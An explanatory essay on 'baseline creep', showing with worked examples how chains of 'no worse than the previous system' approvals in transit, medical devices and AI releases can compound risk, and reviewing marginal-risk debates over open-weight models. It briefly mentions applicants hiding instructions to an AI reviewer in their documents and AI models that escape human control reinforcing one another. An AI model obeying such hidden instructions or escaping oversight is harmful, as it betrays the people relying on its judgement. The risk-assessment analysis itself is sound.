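# Baseline creep: how a chain of "no worse than the last one" comparisons can raise risk

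## How a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable risk

Baseline creep is the growth in risk that occurs when each accepted system becomes the standard for the next, even though every new system passes its safety comparison. It can arise wherever someone approves a new product because it is no worse, or only a little worse, than one already in use. Regulators approve some drugs and many medical devices this way, transport authorities use such comparisons to judge trams, and AI companies use them to decide how well to protect a new model.

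Suppose a city runs driverless buses and replaces the whole fleet every two years, while traffic stays constant. The first model injures 100 people a year. The city accepts any new model that injures at most 5% more people than the one it replaces. The second model injures 105 people a year, the third about 110, and each later model 5% more than the one before. After fifteen replacements, the buses injure 208 people a year. Nobody falsified a test or broke the rule, and an inspector checking any single replacement would have found the permitted 5% increase.

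A baseline is the system or state of the world to which an assessor compares a new system's risk. Here it is always the outgoing bus. The city relies on a comparative claim, which is a safety claim of the form "no worse than X" rather than "risk is below Y". The 5% is the margin, or how much worse than the baseline a new system may be and still pass. Marginal risk is the risk a new system adds compared with a stated baseline, and total risk is the risk from all the systems in use. A marginal risk figure means little without its baseline. For example, the last bus in the chain adds about 10 injuries a year compared with the bus before it, and 108 compared with the first.

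*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible baselines for AI models: human performance on the same task, the state of the world in some earlier year, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. It also notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, since catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release raises the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. It adds that increases that look acceptable for each release can compound into a substantial increase in total risk.

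Comparative rules are older than AI policy. French law applies one called GAME, "globalement au moins équivalent" (overall at least equivalent), to metros, tramways and similar systems. The state's technical service for guided transport (STRMTG) explains in its guide *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) that a new or modified system must be at least as safe overall as the existing system or comparable ones, taking account of progress in good practice and experience in service. A project may make up for a weakness in one component with a strength in another, but it may not offset a higher risk of derailment, collision or fire with a lower risk of hitting single pedestrians. Railway engineers also know the principle by an earlier name, GAMAB ("globalement au moins aussi bon", overall at least as good), which Global Railway Review describes as comparison with an equivalent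 reference system.

For automated cars, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) proposed a stricter comparison than GAME, which allows a project to be only as safe as its baseline. The commission considered licensing justifiable only if the systems promise less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks".

Baseline creep resembles two better-known ideas. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, used "normalization of deviance" to describe how engineers came to accept damage they had once treated as a warning. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly used "shifting baseline syndrome" to describe how each generation of researchers tends to take the fish stocks of its own youth as the natural state. Both ideas concern habit and memory, but a formal rule can produce baseline creep even among people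 who remember every earlier step and always follow the rule.

### Why exact comparisons cannot drift

If R(A) is the true risk of system A, then "B is no worse than A" means R(B) ≤ R(A). If C is also no worse than B, then R(C) ≤ R(B) ≤ R(A), so C is no worse than A, even though nobody compared the two. This property is called transitivity, and it extends to any number of steps. If each bus's true risk is no higher than its predecessor's, the hundredth bus is no riskier than the first.

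Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) apply this in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* to study how a regulator could approve a stream of updates to medical software that learns from data. In one of their schemes, some approved versions also serve as benchmarks, and each benchmark must be superior to the one before it. The scheme does not test a benchmark against all its predecessors, because as long as conditions stay constant, a benchmark superior to the previous one is also superior to all the earlier ones.

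However, this guarantee only means that no later system is riskier than the first, which may itself have been unsafe. It also assumes that the assessor compares true risks instead of estimates, allows no margin for added risk, and measures every system under the same conditions, and that each new system replaces the old one. Few approval schemes meet all these assumptions, and each unmet assumption lets risk grow in a different way.

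### How real chains fail

A margin is the plainest departure. "At most 5% worse" is not a transitive relation: B can be 5% worse than A, and C 5% worse than B, while C is 10.25% worse than A. If the margin is a proportion m of the current risk, then after n steps risk can reach

R₀ × (1 + m)ⁿ

where R₀ is the risk of the first system. With m at 5%, fifteen steps give 1.05¹⁵, or 2.08 times the starting risk. A 1% margin doubles risk in 70 steps and a 10% margin in eight. If the margin is instead a fixed amount, say five injuries at every step, growth follows a straight line and the buses injure 175 people a year after fifteen replacements.

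These figures are upper limits, which risk reaches only if every manufacturer uses the whole allowance. A run of safer buses would lower the baseline risk. In drug trials, statisticians call the effect bio-creep, and simulations show that it depends heavily on the quality of the new treatments that companies put forward.

A margin per step also rewards small steps. A bus that is 10% more dangerous than the current one fails the city's test, but a manufacturer can reach the same level of danger by introducing two buses in succession, each 4.9% worse than the last. The essay *Marginal risk is BS* argues that AI developers can likewise shrink the marginal risk of each release by moving at the same pace in smaller steps. A limit on the increase per year would close that loophole for one developer, but if ten developers each get their own yearly limit, the total allowed increase is ten times as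 large.

When safety is measured in several ways, a series of updates can worsen every measure even though each update improves one. Feng and colleagues let an update pass if it is better than the current version on at least one measure and no worse by more than a set margin on any other. Their measures are sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), with a margin of five percentage points on each. In one simulation, every update the manufacturer proposes loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, with the two measures swapping roles each time. Every update meets the criterion, but both measures are 1.25 points below their starting values after two updates and five points below after eight.

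No finite test measures risk exactly, so setting the margin to zero would restore transitivity only in theory. Suppose the old bus fails in 10 of 1,000 test runs and the new one in 15. The new bus's observed failure rate is 50% higher, but a standard significance test finds no significant difference, because chance alone could easily produce a gap that large. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, warns against treating such a result as evidence of equivalence, since it may only mean that the test was too small. The sound procedure is to set a margin before seeing the data and then check whether the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference stays within it. Here the interval runs from about 0.5 percentage points better to 1.5 points worse, so the new bus would not meet a margin of half a point. A city that required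 only "no significant difference" would have accepted it, and might accept its successor in the same way.

Even a well-designed test passes some systems that should fail. If the chance of a wrongful pass is one in twenty, and manufacturers submit twenty buses that should all fail, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming independent tests. That mistake lasts, because the worse bus becomes the baseline for the next comparison. Wrongly failing a better bus leaves the baseline where it was, so the two kinds of error do not simply cancel out.

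Risk can also rise because conditions change between tests. Say bus B injures 9 people a year on dry roads where bus A injured 10, and the city accepts it. The service then expands into icy suburbs, where B injures 40 people a year and A would have injured 20. The next manufacturer tests bus C against B on ice, records 39 injuries, and passes. Both comparisons were exact and allowed no margin, but on ice C injures nearly twice as many people as A would have. Statistical corrections offer limited help here. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier methods for controlling the accumulation of errors work only if the data come from one unchanging distribution throughout. Feng and colleagues find it difficult even to define a wrong approval when the ranking of models changes often.

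Transitivity also doesn't account for the number of systems in use, because it applies to one system at a time. A city that adds new buses while keeping its old ones has more sources of harm, even if each new bus is no worse than the last. Suppose ten independent systems each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. Each is no worse than the last, but the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If all ten would fail together from a shared cause, the chance would stay at 1%, and if their failures never coincided, it would be 10%. *Marginal risk is BS* uses similar arithmetic, with ten companies that each add 1%, and concedes in a footnote that such a sum overstates the danger where risks overlap or share a cause. Williams and colleagues think the sum could also understate the danger, since several AI models that escaped human control might make one another more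 dangerous. The problem is hardest to fix for open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters and nobody can recall them.

A reader replied to the essay with an extreme example in which each of several developers has an 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. The first system built decides the outcome, and it has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of catastrophe is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two, and 89.3% with three. The third developer adds less than three percentage points because the total risk was already so high. A low marginal risk is therefore compatible with almost any level of total risk.

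Some schemes compare designs more than measured outcomes, and their weak point is how they judge similarity. For example, a second bus might be the first with new doors, the third might be the second with new brakes, and the fourth might have different sensors. By the tenth, little of the original remains, but the first bus's years of safe service still support the approval. US medical device law allows chains of this kind because manufacturers can compare a new device with one already on the market, called a predicate. STRMTG tries to make such comparisons more reliable by requiring a project to identify every difference from its reference system, understand the conditions under which that system runs safely, and document the whole new system instead of the differences alone. Similarly, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers re-test the affected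 parts of a model after any material change in its training data, architecture or tools, when they might otherwise rely on an earlier assessment. Both precautions help with the latest step, but listing the tenth bus's differences from the ninth or re-testing its sensors doesn't reveal the differences that built up between the first bus and the ninth.

Finally, a baseline can move for reasons unrelated to any approval. If human drivers become more distracted, a rule of "safer than a human driver" admits a more dangerous automated car than it did before. If a rival AI company releases a poorly protected model, a developer that compares itself with the market has a weaker standard to meet. This is not strictly baseline creep, because no acceptance moved the baseline, but the effect on later approvals is the same. In a related case, a new tramway could be credited with the road accidents avoided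 by travellers who switch from cars. STRMTG forbids this, reasoning that it would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. In AI, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and notes that developers do not consistently state which they use.

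### Four rules for the baseline

How far risk can drift over a series of approvals depends on what happens to the baseline after each one. With a rolling baseline, each newly accepted system becomes the standard for the next. A fixed baseline stays tied to one date or system. A best-so-far baseline changes only when a safer system appears. Assessors can also limit total risk instead of comparing systems. They add up the risk from everything in use and reject any system that would push the total above the limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, describes a similar choice between static historical standards and assessments of marginal risk. It warns that static standards could handicap a developer whose competitors take fewer precautions, and that marginal assessments may allow "risk creep".

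The bus example shows how the rules differ. The first model again injures 100 people a year. Manufacturers then offer eight successors that injure, in order, 104, 108, 90, 94, 98, 102, 107 and 112 people a year. The margin is 5%, the limit on total risk is 110 injuries a year, and each accepted model replaces the one in service. The table gives the yearly injuries from the bus in service after each decision.

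| Injuries from the proposed bus | Rolling baseline | Fixed baseline | Best-so-far baseline | Limit of 110 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 104 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| 108 | 108 | 104 (refused) | 104 (refused) | 108 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| 98 | 98 | 98 | 94 (refused) | 98 |
| 102 | 102 | 102 | 94 (refused) | 102 |
| 107 | 107 | 102 (refused) | 94 (refused) | 107 |
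| 112 | 112 | 102 (refused) | 94 (refused) | 107 (refused) |

With a rolling baseline, the city accepts all eight buses and ends with the most dangerous of them. The third successor was a real improvement, but the five that followed erased it through a series of small increases in risk. A fixed baseline limits injuries to 105, but it lets them rise from 90 to 102 because it only requires each new bus to be about as safe as the original. With a best-so-far baseline, the city keeps most of the improvement, ending at 94. However, it refuses the bus with 98 injuries, which is safer than the original and may have been cheaper or able to serve more people.

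The limit of 110 gives a worse final result here than the fixed or best-so-far baseline because of the number chosen. A city that set the limit at 95 would have had to replace its first bus. The limit is more useful when systems accumulate. Suppose each accepted fleet stays on the road and the new one serves additional routes with the same amount of traffic. After all eight proposals, yearly injuries across all the fleets total 915 with a rolling baseline, 588 with a fixed one and 388 with a best-so-far baseline. Under the limit they stay at 100, because every proposed fleet would add more than the ten injuries the limit still allows. A city that wants the extra routes must either find a far safer bus or raise the limit and justify the new figure.

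Feng and colleagues tested a rolling and a fixed rule on simulated software updates, and neither did better in every case. When proposals slowly worsened, the rolling rule consistently allowed drift, and by the end both sensitivity and specificity were significantly below those of the first version. In another simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of recovery. The rolling rule gave the best average performance in that simulation. The fixed rule did worst, hardly better than approving everything, presumably because by then almost any proposal could match the original version. Feng and colleagues' own policies require an update to be acceptable compared with all previously approved versions, which is close to using a best-so-far baseline, and these policies controlled the drift in the first simulation.

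An assessor can also combine rules. *Improved Efficiency for Cross-Arm Comparisons via Platform Designs* (2021), a paper on trials that test several treatments at once, proposes that a treatment should pass only if its risk is below

min(δ, r + ε)

where r is the risk under the most effective of the other treatments, ε is the margin, and δ is an absolute threshold. The threshold is there because all the other treatments might be useless, in which case a result close to the best of them would prove nothing. US nuclear regulators worked along similar lines in draft guidance that the NRC (1997) discussed, which concerned changes to existing power plants. Increases in risk had to be small, and so did their cumulative effect. The draft also set guideline values for a plant's own risk, at one core damage event per 10,000 reactor years and one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000, above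 which the regulator would not normally permit further increases.

GAME is also a mixture. STRMTG advises projects to prefer a reference system that entered service recently, which on its own would be a rolling baseline. But the project must also identify where current standards and technical guidance differ from those used for the reference system, and close or justify each gap. As long as good practice gets stricter, this requirement tends to make successive systems safer. How well it works depends on how readily the authorities accept the justifications.

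### How the defect hides in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When the argument rests on a comparison, the case for the latest bus has roughly this form:

1. The previous bus was acceptably safe.
2. The new bus is at most 5% more dangerous than the previous one.
3. A bus at most 5% more dangerous than an acceptable one is acceptable.
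4. The new bus is therefore acceptable.

Nearly all the evidence in the file concerns line 2. Engineers run the trials, statisticians compute the interval, and an independent reviewer can check both. Line 1 is often missing because everyone treats the previous bus's approval as proof of it. A reviewer who looks up that approval finds the same kind of file, with good evidence that the previous bus was close to the one before it. The search ends at the first bus, which the city may have accepted because it was already running or because the public put up with its accidents. Each comparison is sound, but no file contains a reason to think that the baseline was acceptable.

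Line 3 also has a defect. It sounds reasonable in any single file, but repeated often enough it would make any level of risk acceptable. In the same way, if removing one grain never stopped a heap from being a heap, a heap could have no sand in it. Setting the margin to zero fixes line 3 but does not change line 1, so if the starting point was bad, even a chain of perfect comparisons would preserve it.

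STRMTG's guide addresses the problem of line 1. It says that a new system cannot be put into service on the grounds that it is equivalent to an unsatisfactory one, and it warns that conformity with a system already in operation is not necessarily enough for authorisation. A reference system must have been in service for at least two years with a favourable record, which the agency defines as experience that has revealed no safety defect through an accident or a near-accident. This is a reasonable check for frequent accidents but a weak one for rare accidents, because a system that causes a catastrophe once in twenty years on average has about a 90% chance of going two years without one. Counting near-accidents makes a defect more likely to be detected, provided that the catastrophe is of a kind that near-accidents tend to precede.

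A reviewer could expose the problem by checking the new system's estimated absolute risk and how much it differs from that of the first system in the chain. For the fifteenth replacement bus, these figures are 208 injuries a year and an increase of 108. The file used to approve that bus could be accurate and still omit both figures, because it only had to compare the bus with the one before it.

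## The case for comparing each system with what already exists

Supporters of a rolling baseline rarely use that term. In AI policy they call it assessing marginal risk, and they have argued for it most fully in the debate over open-weight models, where a developer must decide whether to publish a model's parameters when similar models are already available. They know that a comparison leaves total risk unknown, but they argue that someone deciding whether to allow one more system needs to know what difference that system will make, and can often measure little else.

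### Harm that would happen anyway

Refusing a system prevents only the harm that would not have occurred without it. On this counterfactual view, the quantity to estimate is

marginal risk of B = risk in the world with B − risk in the same world without B

Suppose 1,000 fraudsters write scam emails with models they downloaded for free, and a developer is deciding whether to publish another model that writes them equally well. If the developer holds it back, the fraudsters will keep using the models they have, and their victims will lose just as much money. People who wanted the new model for honest work will have to go without it.

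This reasoning leads to a rolling baseline, because the world without the new model still contains every model released before it. A comparison with 2023 technology would show how much risk all the releases since then have added. That may be worth knowing, but a decision about the next model can't undo those releases.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that an open-weight language model can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but that anyone can already find such information on the internet. Researchers who test only the model will therefore report a danger, even if a comparison with a search engine would show that it adds nothing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers gave comparison with what already exists more weight for the company's open-weight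 models than for its earlier releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are public.

Showing that the same harm is possible by other means isn't enough to support the argument. If the existing tools require skill or money and the new one doesn't, more people will attempt the harm, and withholding the new tool would prevent some of it.

### Why differences are easier to measure

No practical test can show directly that an AI model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. It would take about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe to support that figure with 95% confidence. But researchers can compare a new model with existing tools in an ordinary experiment. They give one group of volunteers the model and internet access, give another group internet access alone, and set both a task that resembles one step of a real attack. With about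 170 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 65%.

A comparison also removes unknowns that affect both systems equally. If the same fraction of successful attempts ends in disaster with either system, the system with more successes is more dangerous, whatever that fraction is. But to estimate how much extra harm it will cause, an assessor still needs to know the fraction and how many people will try. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, conceded the difficulty in a 2024 report that otherwise favours the comparative approach. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as saying that even with perfect forecasts of model performance, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is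 extremely difficult".

Kapoor and colleagues cite two such studies from early 2024, in which language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. As with the two buses that failed 10 and 15 test runs, the lack of a significant difference does not establish that the two are equivalent. A result for one generation of models also can't be assumed to hold for the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers have since released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

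### Restrictions have costs

Restricting a system also withholds its benefits, so the restriction should be in proportion to the risk it removes. The NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) uses marginal risk to help policymakers avoid imposing unduly stricter rules on open-weight models than on alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, goes further. Its author would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures could not reduce. Such measures exist outside the model. For example, banks can block suspicious transactions, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can control what they supply. The author also argues that keeping the best models closed would leave businesses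 and public agencies dependent on a few companies whose models they could neither inspect nor adapt. The author would still accept a rule requiring developers to obtain independent evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision.

The principle is hard to dispute, but how much restriction it supports depends on the facts at the time. The commentary relies on a claim, made in August 2025, that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. If that stops being true, the same principle supports tighter restrictions. The author also wants restrictions to wait for confident evidence. This matters more for open-weight models than for most products because a developer cannot take back a model published by mistake, while one wrongly withheld can still be published later.

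### Six steps for assessing an open-weight model

Kapoor and colleagues turned the counterfactual argument into a procedure, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security. It applies to one kind of misuse at a time. For spear phishing, in which a fraudster sends emails tailored to the victim, an assessor would proceed as follows:

1. Identify the threat. The assessor names the likely attackers, their resources and the way they would use the model.
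2. Establish the existing risk. This is the damage that spear phishing does without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and warnings built into operating systems, and how well they work.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The assessor asks whether an open-weight model lets attackers get past those defences, or do more damage than they could with closed models and older tools.
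5. Judge how easily defenders could respond, including with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve.

They then used the steps to review seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse. Only the study of child sexual abuse material completed every step. It found that less than 1% of such material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, which gives later researchers a baseline. It also traced most of the computer-generated images to an openly available family of models.

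| Misuse studied | Evidence of marginal risk | Example of what was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spear phishing | None | Whether the emails get past existing filters |
| Malware | None | Comparison with closed models and online information |
| Disinformation | None | The cost of spreading posts, which probably exceeds the cost of writing them |
| Biological weapons | None | Comparison with what an attacker could learn online |
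| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Direct comparison with closed models and other technologies |
| Sexual images made without consent | Partial | Comparison with closed models and tools such as Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse material | Complete | Nothing |

Because of these gaps, six of the seven studies could not, on their own, establish that open-weight models increase the risk to society. Kapoor and colleagues caution that the gaps do not make the earlier studies wrong or show that the risks are small. Readers will take the table as a reason to wait if they think developers must prove a release safe, or to go ahead if they think regulators must prove it dangerous.

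The same steps gave opposite results in two worked cases. For software that finds security flaws automatically, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low. Attackers had used such tools for years, and defenders could use the new models too. Closed models offered little extra protection because requests to find flaws in code are often legitimate. When the researchers showed the same vulnerable function to ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2, both found the flaw. The researchers made this judgement in February 2024, assuming that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that accounts of malicious actors using AI in cyberattacks have since become more frequent and detailed, so the assumption needs checking again.

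For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk. People could already make such images with Photoshop, and one earlier automated service had produced more than 100,000 of them. Open-weight models added to the risk because users could adapt them to depict a particular person, and others without expertise could then use the adapted version. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread was no longer feasible, although platforms could still remove versions built for this purpose.

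Steps 2 and 3 describe the world "absent open foundation models", meaning one with no open-weight models. An assessor who follows these steps literally measures the risk added by the whole category, so earlier releases do not raise the baseline. But Kapoor and colleagues also allow comparisons with the status quo and with hypothetical alternatives, such as releasing the same model only through a controlled service. The framework therefore doesn't require a rolling baseline, but assessors create one when they count earlier open-weight models as part of the existing risk.

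Kapoor and colleagues also note that their procedure covers only known kinds of misuse and offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks. They therefore say that it is not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model.

### How official bodies have used the idea

The NTIA's report made the rolling baseline explicit. President Biden had ordered it in October 2023, and the agency received 332 public comments, many of which urged it to focus on marginal risk. In the report's background chapter, the agency counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

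- It is greater for models with widely available weights than for comparable closed models.
- It is greater for these large, general models than for smaller models or other technologies, such as search engines.
- It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those already released.

The third condition makes the baseline move over time. The agency justified this condition by arguing that nobody can easily withdraw a model after its release, so restrictions work best on models that are not yet public.

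The NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act, including by limiting access to models. Among other things, it wanted the government to track how long it takes for a capability of the best closed models to appear in open ones. A long delay would give officials a chance to study a capability before anyone could download it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the delay at less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

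International advice has since become more guarded. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, described a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged as marginal risk. The 2026 edition presents this method as one approach among others, cautions that a release's effect on risk is complex to estimate, and adds the warning about compounding increases. It also remains unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

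The newest version among developers is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from the Chinese AI company Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI. It uses marginal risk to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them needs standardised tests, and one well below them needs only lighter checks. This saves effort where a release changes little, but the baseline rises with every advance in closed models, so a model that required an audit last year might need only light checks today, with the same capabilities. Two provisions limit this effect. Developers must suspend a release that crosses certain red lines, however it compares with other models, and the framework advises them to review periodically whether cumulative trends should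 change the threshold for release.

### Comparing systems without knowing the right answers

The measurement argument also applies to ordinary workplaces. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, considers an organisation that wants to replace part of an existing process with AI but has no correct answers to check either one against. It gives several reasons why those answers may be missing. Nobody can know what a defendant held in jail would have done if released. Fraud by an approved supplier may take years to surface. Having three experts spend five hours on every submitted paper would cost too much, and some organisations would rather not record how often their own reviewers err.

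MARIA divides risk into separate items, including safety, fairness, privacy and cost, and compares the two systems on each. Evaluators cannot observe most of these directly, so they choose from three kinds of substitute measure. For predictability, they check whether a system gives the same answer when they repeat or reword a question. For capability, they use benchmark scores, agreement with human reviewers, speed and cost. For what Chen and colleagues call interaction dominance, they make the systems compete in automatically scored games, such as trying to change each other's stated beliefs.

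One system ranks above another only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. If each is better on some measure, the two are incomparable. An organisation that adopted only systems that ranked above their predecessors could not get worse on those measures, provided that the measures and test conditions stayed the same and the results were accurate. The rule allows no margin for worse results, so it avoids the trade-offs that let both sensitivity and specificity fall in Feng and colleagues' simulation.

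In the case study, two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third person reviews it if their weighted totals differ by more than a threshold, such as one point. The team wanted to replace one of the first two reviewers with a language model. Chen and colleagues assumed that the existing process carried tolerable risk, that the model had not learned to copy the faults in the organisation's past decisions, and that it would not bring new kinds of risk too large for the existing safeguards. They then ran the model ten times on each application and tested it with reworded and reordered text.

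The human reviewers and the model scored consistently, but at systematically different levels, and the model was slightly more sensitive to wording. The model agreed only moderately with the reviewers, and generally less than they agreed with one another. Replacing a person with the model changed how often a third review was needed and may have shifted scores slightly in favour of large vendors. It also made the work faster, but applicants could now cheat by hiding instructions to the model in their documents.

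These results give the organisation a useful list of things to fix, but they do not settle whether the new process is riskier. Chen and colleagues applied only the first two of the method's four phases and reported no figures. Their ranking rule would treat the two processes as incomparable, because the new one does better on some measures and worse on others. Consistency is also a limited substitute for accuracy, since a reviewer can consistently undervalue small firms. Finally, the comparison cannot show that the existing process is acceptable, which is the first line missing from the safety case. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people usually accept an existing process because it has caused no major failure or because they have nothing better.

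### When the comparison is enough

A comparison guarantees that risk does not rise only if the new system replaces the old one and the rule allows no margin, as with the buses. The new system must also serve the same people for the same purposes, because a tool that is safe for experts may not be safe for everyone and, as Williams and colleagues point out, accidents such as harmful health advice are likely to increase with the number of users. An assessor can conclude that the new system is acceptable, and not just no worse, only if someone has also judged the baseline acceptable on other grounds.

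European railway law includes a version of the fourth condition in its common safety method, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). According to the course notes *Use of reference system*, a reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval in the country where the new system will run. The second requirement stops an old design from serving as a baseline after the authorities have tightened their standards.

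A hospital that replaces its prescription software can meet all four conditions. Say the old program checks 200,000 prescriptions a year and misses 40 dangerous drug combinations. The hospital's safety board accepted that level after reviewing ten years of injuries. The new program would miss 36, which would be no more dangerous on average. The hospital removes the old program and uses the new one on the same wards. The board can approve the change without knowing what fraction of missed combinations will kill someone, because whatever that fraction is, 36 misses will do less harm than 40.

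The manufacturer then offers the new program to the public as a phone app and cites the hospital's approval. People use it for two million checks a year, and at the same error rate it misses 360 dangerous combinations. Without the app, they would have asked pharmacists, who would have missed 100. The app therefore causes 260 extra misses a year, even though it is no worse than the program the hospital accepted. It has replaced pharmacists instead of the old program, and the hospital's board never considered untrained people using it at home.

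A defender of marginal risk can fairly reply that the manufacturer chose the wrong baseline. Under the counterfactual argument, the app should be compared with what people would otherwise have done, which is ask a pharmacist, and it fails that comparison.

### Whether the argument permits every later step

A harder objection is that the argument allows baseline creep even when the assessor has chosen the right counterfactual, because the same argument applies to every later release. *Marginal risk is BS* draws an analogy to a biological laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its director defends its poor security by pointing to another laboratory that is just as careless.

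The comparison is only partly fair. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the second adds almost one percentage point to the monthly risk, so anyone calculating marginal risk correctly would reject it. The objection is stronger when harms overlap. Suppose two developers are about to publish models that would help the same attackers equally. Each can truthfully say that its release will make no difference because the other's will do the damage anyway. If both held back, the attackers would get neither model, but neither developer's calculation shows this. The essay therefore calls such reasoning anti-cooperative. Other critics call for a fixed baseline or a limit on total risk.

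Defenders reply that a low marginal risk was never meant to be permission to release a model. The NTIA says that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another that is equally unsafe, and that both open and closed models need their risks managed. On this view, the response to a high total risk should be measures that can lower it. Withholding the latest of ten similar models leaves the other nine in use, whereas better spam filters or checks on orders for synthetic DNA work against all ten. If the total is rising, the government can watch the trend and step in when a model makes a substantial difference.

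That is a good answer for a model that adds no risk, but a weaker one for a series of models that each add a little. The NTIA itself observed that restrictions work best before release and that the evidence to justify them might emerge only afterwards. By then, the model is part of the baseline for the next decision. Better defences can still reduce the harm, but they have to keep pace with every release. To stop the series, someone would have to track the total risk and be willing to refuse a model that adds little by itself, and a rolling baseline gives them no grounds to do so.

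## The case for a fixed baseline or a limit on total risk

Critics of the rolling baseline have proposed supplying those grounds with a fixed baseline or a limit on total risk. Many want both, but the two rules address different problems. A fixed baseline stops successive models from becoming gradually more dangerous, but it does not stop their number from growing.

### A baseline that stays in 2023

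Suppose fraudsters using 2023 technology trick 2 out of every 100 people they approach. Four developers then propose models, one after another, that would raise the figure to 4, 6, 8 and 10. A model passes if it adds at most 5 victims per 100 to the baseline. With a rolling baseline, all four models pass because each adds only 2 victims to the previous model's figure. If the baseline stays at the 2023 level, the first two models still pass, but the last two fail because they add 6 and 8 victims.

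In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Michael Chen and Jide Alaga (2025) call the 2023 baseline "pre-AI" and a baseline that includes already available models "post-AI".

The name "pre-AI" is imprecise for a 2023 baseline, since millions of people were already using ChatGPT that year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) instead starts from the damage that criminals would do if they gained no significant benefit from AI, then estimates how much more they would do if all of them made full use of it. This method counts any harm that the models of 2023 made possible as added risk, while a 2023 baseline would include that harm in the starting point.

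The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) illustrates the inconsistency that Chen and Alaga found in developers' safety policies. In mid-2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess a model's risk before safeguards. Microsoft compared a model with the tools and information then available, including open-weight models. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that existing tools, including other companies' frontier models, could not already produce. Amazon looked for a material advantage over "other publicly available research or existing tools", but it is unclear whether a rival's AI model counts as a tool.

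Because these baselines differ, two companies could get the same test results for the same model and still report different marginal risks. In the fraud example, the third model adds six victims per hundred by Anthropic's method and two by Meta's. Someone who reads only that the model's marginal risk is low cannot tell which baseline the company used.

Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which baseline they use and disclose more about the factors that contribute to risk. This information would let outsiders work out how much risk has grown over a series of assessments, which is hard to see when each is read separately. Chen and Alaga also want developers to be ready to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high, which no choice of baseline would achieve by itself.

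### How a fixed baseline works in a company's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, uses a fixed 2023 baseline for one of its thresholds. The threshold concerns new chemical and biological weapons that could cause a disaster at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic regards scarce human expertise as the main barrier to developing them and estimates that perhaps a few hundred people have it. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work, from design to deployment, that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of these specialists. A footnote defines "otherwise" as in a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

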